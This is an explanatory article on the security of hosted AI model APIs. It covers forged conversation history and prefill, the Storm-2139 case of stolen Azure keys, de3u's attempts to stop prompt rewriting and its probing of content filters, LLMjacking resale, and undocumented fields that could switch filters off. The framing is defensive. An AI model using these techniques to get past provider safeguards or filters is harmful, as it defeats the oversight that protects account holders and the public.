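# Altered API requests and the security of hosted AI models

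## How a hosted model handles a request

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's servers, and other people use it over a network. They never hold the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Instead, their programs send the provider application programming interface (API) requests. Each request is a structured message with an address, headers, a credential and a body of named fields. The provider's servers process the request and send text back. Developers reach the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini this way, and most products built on those models, from customer-service chats to coding assistants, are programs that write such requests on somebody's behalf.

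Whoever writes a request to a hosted model decides what goes into it. This is usually intended, as when a developer picks a model, caps the length of the answer and adds some instructions. A security problem arises when a caller sends something that the provider, or the business whose application the caller is using, did not mean that caller to send, and the servers act on it. The caller might reach a model reserved for someone else, weaken a safety setting, supply a false conversation history, extract confidential information or degrade the service for other customers. These problems are easier to understand after seeing how a normal request is handled.

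### A question about Lisbon

Suppose a small travel agency has a chat window on its website, and a visitor asks what to pack for Lisbon in March. The visitor's browser sends the question to the agency's server, which puts it in an API request and sends that to the model's provider. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its Claude models, documents a typical format for requests and responses. The steps in between, as described here, are the general pattern, and a particular service may merge or reorder some of them.

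The request arrives at an endpoint, an address where the service accepts one kind of request. The servers first authenticate the request using an API key in one of its headers. The key is a secret string that identifies the agency's paying account. The servers look it up to find the account's entitlements, which are the models, features and safety settings the agency may use. The provider issues the key and can revoke it, while the agency has to keep it secret. Authentication identifies the account but not the person using the key, so a thief with a copy can pass as the agency.

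A gateway then directs the request to machines that run the model the agency named in one of the fields. The gateway is a server between callers and models that authenticates, routes, logs and sometimes rewrites requests. Other optional fields in Anthropic's format select the region where the processing happens, the class of capacity and, on some models, a faster mode. The provider decides what each name supplied by the caller leads to and whether the account may use it.

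The servers then check the remaining fields, whose values the caller chooses, against the provider's rules. Anthropic caps a request at 100,000 messages, sets a different maximum answer length for each model, and on some models returns an error if the request ends with a prefill, which is text the caller has written as the beginning of the model's answer. A request that passes these checks is correctly formed but may still not be permitted.

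Many services now run the text through a content filter, a separate classifier that can block a prompt or an answer. The provider owns the filter, but the text it examines comes from outside. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) describes a provider with one filter before the model, which measures how statistically unusual the prompt is, and another after it, which scores the answer for safety. Because the provider is hypothetical and the data are simulated, the paper is useful for showing where filters can sit, but not how well real ones work.

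### Tokens, roles and a conversation without memory

The provider's chat template, a fixed format, converts the list of messages into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number. It also inserts markers to show where each message begins and which role it has. The model receives only this sequence. The three common roles are "user" for what the person asked, "assistant" for what the model answered earlier, and "system" for the instructions of whoever built the application. For the travel agency, those instructions might be to stay polite and keep to travel.

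Oddly, the caller fills in the assistant role too. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is because a chat model works by continuing a text and begins afresh with every request. If the visitor follows up with "and in May?", the agency's server must send the system instructions, the first question and the first answer again, along with the new question. Otherwise the model won't be able to determine what "in May" refers to.

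Engineers call such an interface stateless, as does Anthropic. This design lets any free machine take any request, and lets a developer shorten, correct or branch a long conversation without asking the provider to edit a stored copy. But the caller also supplies the record of what the model said earlier, and can forge it.

Each request resends the whole conversation, so the input grows with every question. If the agency's system instructions take 300 tokens, each question 50 and each answer 150, the first request contains 350 input tokens and the tenth, which repeats nine earlier exchanges, contains 2,150. Over ten questions the agency sends 12,500 input tokens, although its instructions and the visitor's questions total only 800. Providers reduce the repeated processing by caching. Under Anthropic's scheme, the servers can keep the processed beginning of a prompt for five minutes or an hour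 and reuse it. So servers can retain some data even when an API is "stateless". The cache exists to save computation, though, and a cached prompt is not evidence that the conversation in it took place.

Tools let the caller supply even more of what the model reads. A developer can describe a function to the model, such as a weather lookup, and the model may respond with a request to use it. For what Anthropic calls client tools, the developer's own program runs the function and returns the result in the next user message. When the model requests Lisbon's weather, it receives whatever the agency's program sends.

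### The answer's way back

After the template has been applied, the inference engine runs the model. This software schedules many customers' requests on shared hardware, so one customer's traffic can affect another's. Both the engine and the model's weights belong to the provider. The model computes a score for every token that could come next, and the engine turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the end of the sequence. This repeats until the model produces an end marker, the answer reaches the caller's length limit, or a stop string chosen by the caller appears.

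A second filter may check the answer. If the agency has asked for streaming, the servers send the answer in pieces as the model produces it, so the filter has to check unfinished text. The provider can hold pieces back for a moment, which slows the answer, but it can't recall a piece that has left. It can ask the receiving program to delete the piece from the screen, but it relies on that program to do so.

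Finally, the service logs the request and bills the account. In Anthropic's format, the reply reports the model used, the reason the answer ended and the number of tokens consumed (2,095 in and 503 out in the example). It also has fields for the category of a refusal and an explanation. The provider produces these figures itself, but the caller may add an opaque identifier for the end user to the log, which Anthropic says it may use to help detect abuse. A dishonest agency can write anything there instead of giving each visitor a separate identifier.

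### Where the guardrails sit

A guardrail is any measure that stops disallowed output. Providers put guardrails in four places, and the request has now passed all of them. Some of these places are more exposed than others to the person who writes the request.

Refusal training is stored in the model's weights. Lee classes everything that training has put there as fixed at deployment and changeable only through costly retraining. An ordinary chat request can't change the weights, but it can select a different model, and it supplies all the surrounding text in which the refusal training has to work.

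System instructions are far more exposed because, in a direct API call, they are part of the request, and the developer writes them and may leave them out. The travel agency's instructions therefore restrict the visitor but not the agency. A provider that wants a rule to bind its customers has to enforce it elsewhere or add its own instructions after the request arrives.

Content filters run on the provider's machines, separately from the model. An altered request can weaken or avoid them only through an opening in the service, such as a field that lowers their strictness, a type of content they do not examine, or an endpoint without a filter. Whether such openings exist depends on the service, and the provider can close them.

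Account monitoring examines many requests together. Lee points out that a provider can learn almost nothing from a single prompt that trips a filter, because it might come from a curious researcher, a typing error or someone's first probe. He proposes assessing the whole session instead, including its accumulating refusals and the rhythm of its requests. A caller can't switch monitoring off by editing a field but can mislead the provider by varying the end-user identifier or using a stolen key. If the key is stolen, the suspicious record builds up against the victim.

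### Three callers

How much of this a person can exploit depends on what access they have. The agency is a paying customer that uses its own key and controls every field in its requests. If it misuses that access, the provider can warn it, or restrict or close its account. Even well-formed requests within the agency's entitlements can be misuse if their purpose is prohibited.

A thief with the agency's key controls the same fields, but the agency gets the bill. If the agency has permission to use a restricted model or a relaxed filter, the thief can use it too. Lee therefore assigns stolen-key abuse to the provider's security team, and harmful use and jailbreaks to its trust and safety team. That seems right, because closing the account, as a provider might do with a bad customer, would punish the agency. It is more useful to revoke the key and tell the agency.

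The visitor to the agency's website should have the least control over the request. Wei and colleagues distinguish access through an API, where the caller can set the conversation history directly, from access through a web page, where the user can submit only the current message. This distinction holds only if the agency's server builds the request. If the agency's web page assembles the whole request in the visitor's browser and the server just attaches the key and forwards it, the visitor can edit any field with ordinary developer tools and send the result with the agency's credentials. The provider receives a valid request from a customer in good standing and has little chance of telling that the customer didn't write it.

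### Altered requests and jailbreaks

Much of the public discussion of AI misuse concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusal training. A jailbreak in the ordinary sense changes only the wording of a request. In Lee's example, the user assigns the model a persona. The request goes to the usual endpoint with the usual fields, and only the text of the user's message is unusual.

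An altered request changes parts of the request other than the wording: the address, a header, the credential, a field, or the roles and order of the messages. One workable test is to send the same user message both ways. If it is refused through the normal application but answered through the edited request, the alteration caused the difference. Under this definition, using a documented option that the account is entitled to use is not an attack, even if the option is unusual.

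Fake conversation history blurs the line between jailbreaks and altered requests. Wei and colleagues got models to treat a fake conversation typed inside one user message as real history. This was possible because the template merges everything into a single sequence, and models recognize the structure of a conversation from its meaning as well as its markers. By the test above, this is a jailbreak, since only the wording changed. Submitting the same fake conversation as separate messages with assistant roles is an alteration. The two may have the same effect on the model, but a server can reliably block only the alteration, because an exact rule can reject a forbidden field or role every time but can't cover every way of phrasing a question.

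### What API security already offers

Web developers faced most of the structural problems before language models had an API. The standard catalogue is the API Security Top 10, which the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP) published in 2019 and revised in 2023. Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?* notes that several of the first five entries are forms of broken authentication or authorisation.

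OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* defines authentication as verifying who someone is, and authorisation as verifying that they may do what they have requested. The API key handles authentication. Authorisation has to be checked again for every item a request touches, and OWASP's categories divide it by the kind of item.

| What the server must authorise | Failure in general terms | Counterpart in a hosted-model request |
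|---|---|---|
| The object | A caller changes an identifier and reaches another user's data | The identifier of a workspace, a stored file or a container |
| The property, or field | A caller reads or sets a field reserved for others | A field that selects a plan, a feature or a safety setting |
| The function | A caller invokes an operation reserved for others | An administrative or internal endpoint |

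Anthropic's documentation gives an example of a correct object check. A request may name the workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account, in which it should run. If the credential belongs to a single workspace, the name must match that workspace, so a caller can't gain access to another one by naming it.

*Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10*, an article from ISACA, the association of IT auditors and security managers, describes a user who moves from a basic plan to a business plan by setting the account type field in a request. The server had a matching field and copied in whatever value the request contained. OWASP's 2019 list called this mass assignment. It listed the reverse fault separately, where a server sends out every field it holds and relies on the client to hide the sensitive ones. Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* quotes release notes saying that the 2023 edition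 merged the two because both come from a failure to check authorisation for each field.

This flaw can do much more damage than a free upgrade. OWASP's *Mass Assignment Cheat Sheet* recounts that in 2012 a user of the code-hosting site GitHub exploited it to attach his own public key to any organisation he liked, which let him change its repositories. Developers can prevent this by listing the fields that a caller may set and ignoring or rejecting the rest. MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, prefers such allowlists to lists of forbidden fields, because a list of forbidden fields covers only those its author remembered and leaves any field added later open by default.

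The older rule behind all of this is that a server should never trust data from the client. The weakness catalogue has an entry for violations of this rule, which GCVE's *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security* reproduces. It describes a server that relies on the client to carry out a mechanism meant to protect the server. GCVE links 285 recorded vulnerabilities to this weakness. A recent one, from August 2026, affected the network-monitoring product WhatsUp Gold. Any authenticated user could invoke restricted actions through an interface for scheduled reports, because the server did not check whether the user was allowed to perform them.

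The provider of a hosted model can follow the rule for most of the request. It can check its own records, rather than rely on the request, to see whether the agency may use a given model, filter setting or endpoint. The conversation is harder to check. ISACA traces object-level failures to servers that do not fully track the client's state and so depend on what the client sends, and stateless chat interfaces are designed to work that way. Unless the provider stores earlier answers or signs them cryptographically, it has nothing against which to check an answer that the caller attributes to the model.

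## Stolen keys and imitated clients: the Azure OpenAI case

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It accused them of using other customers' API keys to make sexual and misogynist images with the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud platform. Microsoft says the keys were valid and that the group also changed the requests it sent with them, which raises the question of how much the keys and the changes each contributed. Most of the detail comes from Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 27 February 2025, and everything taken from it below is Microsoft's allegation.

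### What Microsoft alleges

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content. It concluded that thieves had taken keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. An Azure key is a string of 52 random letters and digits, so guessing one is impractical. In the complaint, Microsoft says it does not know exactly how the thieves got the keys, but it mentions two common routes, keys left in published code and data breaches. Its blog post announcing the complaint, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, is more definite and attributes the access to credentials "scraped from public sources".

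The group allegedly relied on a client program called de3u and a reverse proxy, a server that stands in front of a service and forwards requests to it. De3u gave users a simple page for entering a prompt and choosing image options, so they didn't have to write code. When a user entered a prompt, de3u sent it to the proxy, which passed it to one of a list of Azure endpoints in a request that carried a customer's stolen key and the details of that customer's deployment. When the image was ready, the proxy saved a copy on a rented machine in Virginia, logged the prompt and sent the image back to the user.

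Microsoft claims that the defendants made thousands of harmful images this way, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. Not every user did so. Three of the unnamed defendants apparently got in without paying and then made nothing that broke the terms of use. Microsoft dates the scheme from July to at least September 2024, and believes it would have gone on if the company had not invalidated and replaced the stolen credentials. (One sentence has the defendants still communicating in January 2025, with a drafter's placeholder for the date left in it.)

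### What the software changed

According to Microsoft, de3u used undocumented network APIs to send requests designed to look legitimate.

Microsoft says that its system delivers content made with a customer's key only to the endpoint address that customer specified, and that de3u and the proxy together let a user change that address. The complaint sometimes describes this as redirecting the images and sometimes as redirecting the key, so it is hard to tell exactly which check failed.

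Microsoft alleges that de3u was also designed to try to stop the service from rewriting prompts. Azure's version of DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, revises each prompt by default before generating an image, partly to avoid depicting public figures or producing deceptive images of political candidates. Microsoft does not state how often de3u succeeded in preventing this revision.

Finally, de3u told its users when the service had rejected a prompt under the content policy, and the proxy logged the results of filtering. Honest developers need the same information to tell a blocked prompt from a network fault or an exhausted quota, but an attacker can use it to experiment on the filter. Each result shows which side of the filter's boundary a particular prompt fell on. One person learns little from a few attempts, but a proxy that logs the attempts of many users can build up a record of where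 the boundary lies. Microsoft alleges that the defendants used this feedback, together with their programmatic access, to work out how to get around its measures.

A provider can reveal less by giving only a general reason for each rejection and by limiting accounts whose prompts are repeatedly rejected. Limiting accounts is less effective against stolen keys, because the group can spread its rejected prompts over many customers' accounts so that each has only a few.

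### What came from the key

The alleged gains came from different places, which matters for deciding what to fix.

| What the defendants allegedly got | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Entry to a service reserved for approved customers | The stolen key, because its owner had already met the eligibility rules |
| Images at somebody else's expense | The stolen key, because Azure charges the account behind it |
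| Delivery to an address the customer had not chosen | The altered request |
| Prompts that reached the image model unrevised | The altered request, where the attempt worked |
| Knowledge of which prompts the filter rejected | The service's ordinary replies, which de3u displayed |
| Images without the metadata naming their origin | Editing after the service had delivered the image |

Microsoft argues that the defendants could have reached the level of access they did only by configuring their requests to get round its controls. But the configuration it lists consists largely of a key, a deployment identifier and an endpoint address, which every legitimate request also contains. Much of the alleged imitation therefore consisted of unauthorised people sending correct requests. The undocumented APIs would be a more interesting fault, but Microsoft does not identify them, and its complaint describes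 the ordinary interface that customers use.

Microsoft also does not report a test of the same prompts and keys with unaltered requests, which would settle the matter. The best available evidence is how the scheme ended. If Microsoft is right that replacing the keys stopped it, the altered requests were useless without a working key. A stolen key would still have let someone generate images for free with unaltered requests, subject to the normal filters and rewriting. The key therefore mattered more than the alterations, which made it more useful for one particular kind of abuse.

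Microsoft probably couldn't have told from the form of the requests alone that they came from the wrong program, because customers of a developer API write their own programs and there is no official client to compare them with. A provider that ships its own program, such as a phone app or a coding assistant sold by subscription, can try to check that requests come from that program. A header that names the program proves nothing, since any caller can copy it. Client attestation is stronger evidence. The device's hardware or operating system signs a statement that an unmodified copy of the program is running there, and a caller without the signing key can't forge it. But the signature doesn't show that the person using the program owns the account, or what that person intends, and a genuine client will still send a prohibited prompt or one that another program has typed into it.

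### Could a stolen key carry relaxed filters?

Azure customers can adjust some filter settings, but only customers Microsoft has approved get full control. Microsoft also lets some approved customers turn off abuse monitoring. It normally stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to investigate misuse, but it stores none for customers with monitoring turned off.

As with the travel agency's key, a thief with an approved customer's key might get that customer's relaxed settings without altering anything. In the worst case, the thief's prompts would also not be stored, and the provider would have little to examine afterwards.

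Microsoft does not allege that any of the stolen keys belonged to a customer with modified filters or with monitoring switched off, and nothing in the complaint shows that one did. The software is weak evidence against it, because it included a tool for reporting rejections, which would be unnecessary on an account that rejected nothing. Some of the keys may still have had relaxed settings. A provider could remove this risk by applying relaxed settings only when a request has a short-lived credential or comes from a known network address, in addition to having a valid static key.

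### The legal claims

Microsoft makes seven claims, some of which fit the facts better than others. The most natural is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Microsoft argues that its computers are open only to authenticated customers, that the defendants used them without authorisation, and that the resulting loss exceeded the law's threshold of $5,000 in a year. That loss includes months of work by staff and outside lawyers.

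Two claims rest on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. As Duke Law's *Casebook Chapter Fifteen* explains, the section bans circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately bans trafficking in tools for doing so. Microsoft's theory is that the software behind the API, including the routing and the filters, is the copyrighted work, and that the system of API keys is the measure that controls access to it. The theory is arguable even though the defendants wanted pictures of celebrities and had no interest in copying Microsoft's code, because the section regulates access rather than copying.

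The circumvention argument is vulnerable because a stolen key gives access in exactly the way the system was designed to allow. A defendant could argue that this is unauthorised use and not circumvention. Microsoft has a second argument, because it also alleges that the defendants used technical means to get round the content filters. The distinction between using a stolen key and altering a request could therefore decide a claim. Microsoft seeks $200 to $2,500 per act for at least 2,500 acts, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million for each of the two claims.

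Microsoft's claim under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, concerns the metadata Azure attaches to each image, which records the image's origin and contains Microsoft's trademark. Microsoft argues that harmful images carrying this metadata mislead people about their source. This argument is slightly at odds with the allegation that the defendants' system could remove the metadata, and the claim can only cover images that kept it.

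Microsoft alleges under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) that the group is a continuing enterprise that committed wire fraud and trafficked in stolen access credentials, and it asks for triple damages. The last two claims arise under Virginia law. One is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, in this case the computers. The other is tortious interference with the contracts of the customers whose balances the defendants drained.

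### What has happened in court

*Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin, states that Microsoft filed the original complaint under seal and that the court unsealed it in January 2025. By then the court had issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. Members of the group, which Microsoft tracks as Storm-2139, reacted by speculating about one another's identities. Some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, and several suspected members wrote to those lawyers to blame others.

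In its amended complaint, Microsoft named four people, who it says are in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid entanglement with possible criminal proceedings, but kept the right to bring them again. It also said it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad.

Little public information about the case has appeared since February 2025. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), a page that follows the case, names the judge as Michael Nachmanoff and lists one news report, on the seizure order of January 2025. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations with entries up to June 2026, mentions the seizure of domains in this case but no judgment or arrest. Its entries on two other operations mention arrests in Nigeria and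 prison sentences in Egypt, so Microsoft would have had reason to announce a comparable result here. The omission is only weak evidence that there was none, because a court file may hold rulings that nobody has publicised.

### The trade in stolen access

Storm-2139 was also a business, and Microsoft divides its members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often with different tiers of service and payment; and users, who made the images. Security researchers call this kind of theft LLMjacking. The thief takes over someone's access to a large language model (LLM) and uses or sells it while the victim pays.

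The security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024. *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (The Hacker News, 2024) describes how attackers broke into a vulnerable web application, stole cloud credentials from it and used them to reach Anthropic's Claude models. They used a script to check what each credential could do without running a real query, and a reverse proxy let them sell access without revealing the credentials to customers. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

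By early 2025 the resellers had become quick enough to steal access to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one day after its release, according to Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys*. One proxy that Sysdig recorded held 55 DeepSeek keys along with keys for other services. An operator with that many keys can keep the extra use on each account small enough that its owner may not notice. Some customers wanted sexual images, some wanted school essays, and some lived in countries where they could not otherwise use ChatGPT.

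Researchers at Pillar Security, a security vendor, then used decoys to watch attackers look for unprotected AI servers. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. A linked marketplace sold access to more than 30 providers at 40 to 60 percent below the normal price. The session count measures interest in exposed servers, not the number of victims.

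The largest losses appear in a study that Google's threat intelligence group and its incident-response business, Mandiant, published on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports charges above $100,000 in a day and totals of up to $1 million before the attackers lost access. In one case, an attacker supplying a resale service called Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night charged its customers about $60 a month for an unlimited plan, while a comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250. Google's researchers believe it could make a profit only with stolen keys.

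These are the worst cases that one company's responders saw, and a typical victim may lose far less. *Des accès à l'IA volés puis revendus*, from menow.fr, rightly warns against reading them as an average bill. Comparing them with Sysdig's $46,000 also doesn't show that losses have doubled, because Sysdig estimated what an attack could cost, while Google reported actual losses.

There are better signs of growth. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) quotes Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group, who said his team had seen only a few such incidents at the start of 2026 and was now watching an ecosystem emerge. Some groups specialise in breaking in, while others run what Google calls LLM Mixers, which pool stolen keys, meter their use and resell the access. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*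 (2026) cites an earlier Google report that average prices for AI accounts on the criminal forums Google monitors more than doubled during 2026, while the numbers of buyers and sellers rose sharply. Sellers still charge far less than the providers, with discounts of up to 97 percent according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account.

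### Protecting a key

Every remedy for key theft either makes a key harder to steal or makes a stolen one less useful. None of them depends on the model or its refusal training.

Secret scanning belongs to the first kind. A program searches code for strings that look like keys, ideally before the code is published, and warns the owner or has the key revoked. This can catch keys exposed in public code repositories, where one group in the Google study harvested its keys, according to Help Net Security. But scanning finds keys only in the places it searches. ITmedia describes malware that takes them from the settings files of AI tools on a developer's computer, where they are often stored in plain text.

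Short-lived tokens are less useful to a thief than static keys, because a key works until somebody revokes it, while a token expires by itself, perhaps within an hour. Microsoft advises customers to use tokens from Entra ID, its identity service, for production systems, although keys are the default for most Azure services. Tokens protect much better against a thief who has copied a single string. They help less if the thief has taken over the account that issues them, and in the incidents Google studied, attackers usually got in with a stolen cloud credential rather than a model key. A thief may also do damage before a stolen token expires. One group used a fake sign-up page to trick visitors into pasting in data that contained an active token, which let the group bypass their passwords and multi-factor authentication.

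Network restrictions make the service accept a credential only from addresses the customer has listed. This would probably have stopped Storm-2139's proxy, which was sending other companies' keys from its own machines. It would not stop an intruder who sends requests from inside the customer's cloud.

Spending limits matter because losses can build up quickly. At $125,000 an hour, a monthly invoice comes too late to be a useful warning, and an alert read the next morning is not much better. A hard cap stops the loss without waiting for anyone to react. It also stops the customer's own application, which gives an intruder an easy way to shut the business down, so companies may reasonably prefer separate caps for separate applications. The stolen credential must not carry permission to raise a cap. In one intrusion that ITmedia recounts, the attacker used the victim's cloud account to request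 a larger allowance of graphics processors. Spending limits also don't prevent the first stage of an attack. The group that collected keys from public code tested them with requests too small to set off an alert.

Rotation, the regular replacement of keys, limits how long a stolen key works if nobody notices the theft. It suits slow theft, in which a proxy takes a little from each of many accounts. Even weekly rotation would usually come too late against an attacker who spends $1 million in eight hours, so the owner has to revoke the key as soon as the misuse shows. According to menow.fr, a common mistake is to replace the key in an application's settings without revoking the old one with the provider, which leaves the old key working for anyone who has a copy.

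Revoking stolen keys hurts the resellers. Jet Night announced several outages, which Google's researchers attribute to victims finding the break-ins and cancelling their keys. But revocation may not be enough to protect the victim. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on a group that tried to generate more keys after obtaining one, and on another attacker who kept creating and deleting service accounts, the identities that programs use, to get around rate limits. A victim of such an attack has to find and close every account and key the intruder created. This is much easier if the stolen credential never had permission to create them, and a key that a travel agency's website uses to answer questions about Lisbon doesn't need that permission.

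## Undocumented fields, hidden endpoints and unreleased models

Microsoft accused the group behind de3u of using undocumented APIs but did not say which ones. Undocumented fields and endpoints are those that a service accepts but does not describe in its public documentation. Some are leftovers that do nothing, while others might switch on a feature the caller has not paid for or give access to a model the provider has not released. It is therefore hard to tell from the word "undocumented" how serious the fault was. The danger of a given field or endpoint depends on what the server checks before acting on it.

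### Where undocumented functions come from

Most undocumented fields, hidden endpoints and unreleased models have innocent origins. Engineers need to test a model before customers see it, and the most realistic test uses the servers that customers use. They add an endpoint, a model name or a field for the test, and it may stay there afterwards. In a staged release, the provider installs a new feature on all its machines and then switches it on for a few accounts at a time, so for a while most customers are sending requests to servers that already contain a feature they haven't been told about.

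A caller can use a beta header to name a feature that is still in testing, and the service turns it on for that request. Anthropic lists 26 such names, each ending in a date between July 2024 and May 2026. The list includes two versions of its computer-use tool, presumably so that programs written for the older one keep working. The published format also permits any other string in the header, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the servers recognise more names.

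Providers keep old API versions running because customers dislike rewriting their products. An old version may still accept fields that no longer appear in the documentation, and it may lack checks that engineers added to its successor. Compatibility endpoints accept requests in another company's format, and two formats rarely match exactly. In Anthropic's format, for example, the system instructions have their own field and no message can have the system role, while many other services put those instructions in the list of messages. A program translating between the two must handle a system message that appears partway through a conversation, and how it does this may be undocumented.

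Some fields reach the inference engine by accident. An engine usually has many more settings than the provider means to offer. If the public server passes the whole request body to the engine, all of those settings become part of the API, including some that the provider's own staff may not know about. Upgrading the engine can suddenly add more.

### Why an obscure name protects so little

Keeping a function's name secret does not reliably keep people from using it, because names get out through sample code, error messages, the provider's own apps and contractors' files. A provider can revoke one customer's API key without affecting anyone else, but everyone who uses a hidden endpoint uses the same name for it, so the provider can't withdraw the name from a contractor who has left without changing it for everyone.

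Names are also much easier to guess than keys, because people choose them to be readable. Suppose each of a provider's model names combines one of 10 product names, one of 10 version numbers and one of 60 plausible dates. A program trying one name per second would get through all 6,000 combinations in 100 minutes. An Azure key has more than 10^80 possible values, even if upper- and lowercase letters are treated as the same.

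Obscurity keeps casual users away, and a provider has no duty to advertise its test endpoints, but it shouldn't treat obscurity as a reason to leave out a check.

### A field the service does not expect

Suppose the travel agency's provider has a public server that receives requests, with a content filter and an inference engine behind it. Engineers comparing two versions of the filter created an internal field called "observe only", which makes the filter record its verdict without blocking anything. The agency's developer finds the field's name in some sample code and adds the field to the agency's requests. The public server has not been programmed to handle this field.

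| What the public server does | Result if no internal component acts on the field | Result if the filter acts on the field |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the request | An error | An error |
| Removes the field and continues | A normal answer | A normal answer, with the filter still blocking |
| Forwards the field | A normal answer | An answer with the filter no longer blocking |

If no component acts on the field, forwarding it looks as safe as removing it. A tester may therefore find nothing wrong in March, and an update to the filter in April can then create a vulnerability without any change to the public server.

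Rejecting a request with an unknown field and removing the field both keep the filter on, but only rejection returns an error that alerts the sender to an honest mistake. If the agency asks for stricter filtering and misspells the field, a server that removes unknown fields will apply the ordinary filter, and the agency will think its visitors have protection that they lack. However, rejection breaks programs that send a newer field to an older server. For fields that affect safety or billing, that seems less harmful than ignoring the field without warning.

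"Ignoring" a field can mean either removing it or forwarding it. This ambiguity is dangerous because a public server may never read the "observe only" field but still forward it as part of the original request. It is safer for the server to write a new internal request using only the fields it has checked. This also helps with malformed requests, which two programs may interpret differently, because the engine never receives the caller's original text.

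MITRE prefers an allowlist to a blocklist, which is a list of forbidden fields. Suppose the provider documents 20 fields and its engine accepts 60. A blocklist has to name the other 40, and any it misses will get through. If an upgrade adds five more, the blocklist lets all five through until somebody updates it, while the allowlist keeps them out. The drawback of an allowlist is that a new feature won't work for customers until an engineer adds it to the list. But customers will complain about a missing feature, whereas nobody may notice a field that a blocklist has missed.

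An allowlist of field names is still not enough. The list would have to include the field that names the model, so the server must also check whether the account may use that model. The provider's engineers also still need the "observe only" field for their tests. The server could accept it only from their accounts, or they could use an internal endpoint that customers' requests can't reach. Either way, a customer who sends the field should get the same error as one who sends a made-up field name. If the errors differ, callers can find hidden fields by trying names and comparing the replies.

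### Two endpoints with different rules

A provider may offer one model through a chat endpoint, an older endpoint that takes a single block of text, a batch endpoint that processes thousands of requests overnight, and a compatibility endpoint. Different teams may have written these in different years. If each endpoint has its own copy of the rules, the provider has to make every change four times. Suppose it adds a filter for a new kind of harmful request to the chat endpoint but forgets the batch endpoint. A caller whose prompt the filter blocks can submit it as a batch job and get an answer, using only documented fields and a documented endpoint.

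Some differences between endpoints are sensible. A batch job can use a slower, more thorough filter than a live chat because no one is waiting for an immediate reply. A difference becomes a problem when it changes what the account can obtain. Blocking prefill on one endpoint does little if an older endpoint to the same model still accepts it.

A shared policy layer prevents most of this. Each endpoint translates its requests into one internal format and sends them to a single component, which checks whether the account may use the requested model, fields and values, and applies the content filters. The engine accepts requests only from that component. The existing rules therefore apply automatically when an engineer adds a new endpoint, and bypassing them would take extra work.

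A bug in the shared layer, however, affects every endpoint at once. The layer can also check only what the translation has preserved. If a compatibility endpoint turns a system message into an ordinary user message, a rule about system messages will never apply to it. So the provider still has to send the same request to every endpoint and compare the results. The layer also can't check requests that bypass it, and the routes most likely to bypass it are those engineers have built for colleagues and contractors.

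### The guessed location of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 a small group of people used an unreleased Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, without permission, apparently after guessing where it was. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April but withheld it from general release because it was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and mentions around 40 other organisations. They were to use the model for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

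The news came from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April. The article relied on one unnamed person and on documentation its reporters had viewed. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg dated the group's first access to the day of the announcement.

Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's account of the method. The group belonged to a private Discord channel for people who look for information about unreleased models, partly by using bots to search sites such as GitHub. One person had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for another company. The group combined this access with "an educated guess about the model's online location", based on the format Anthropic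 had used for other models. A data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, had revealed details of that format.

Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* quotes a statement from Anthropic that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that the company had so far detected no breach outside the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems. These statements do not confirm the guess, the contractor's part in it or the connection with Mercor.

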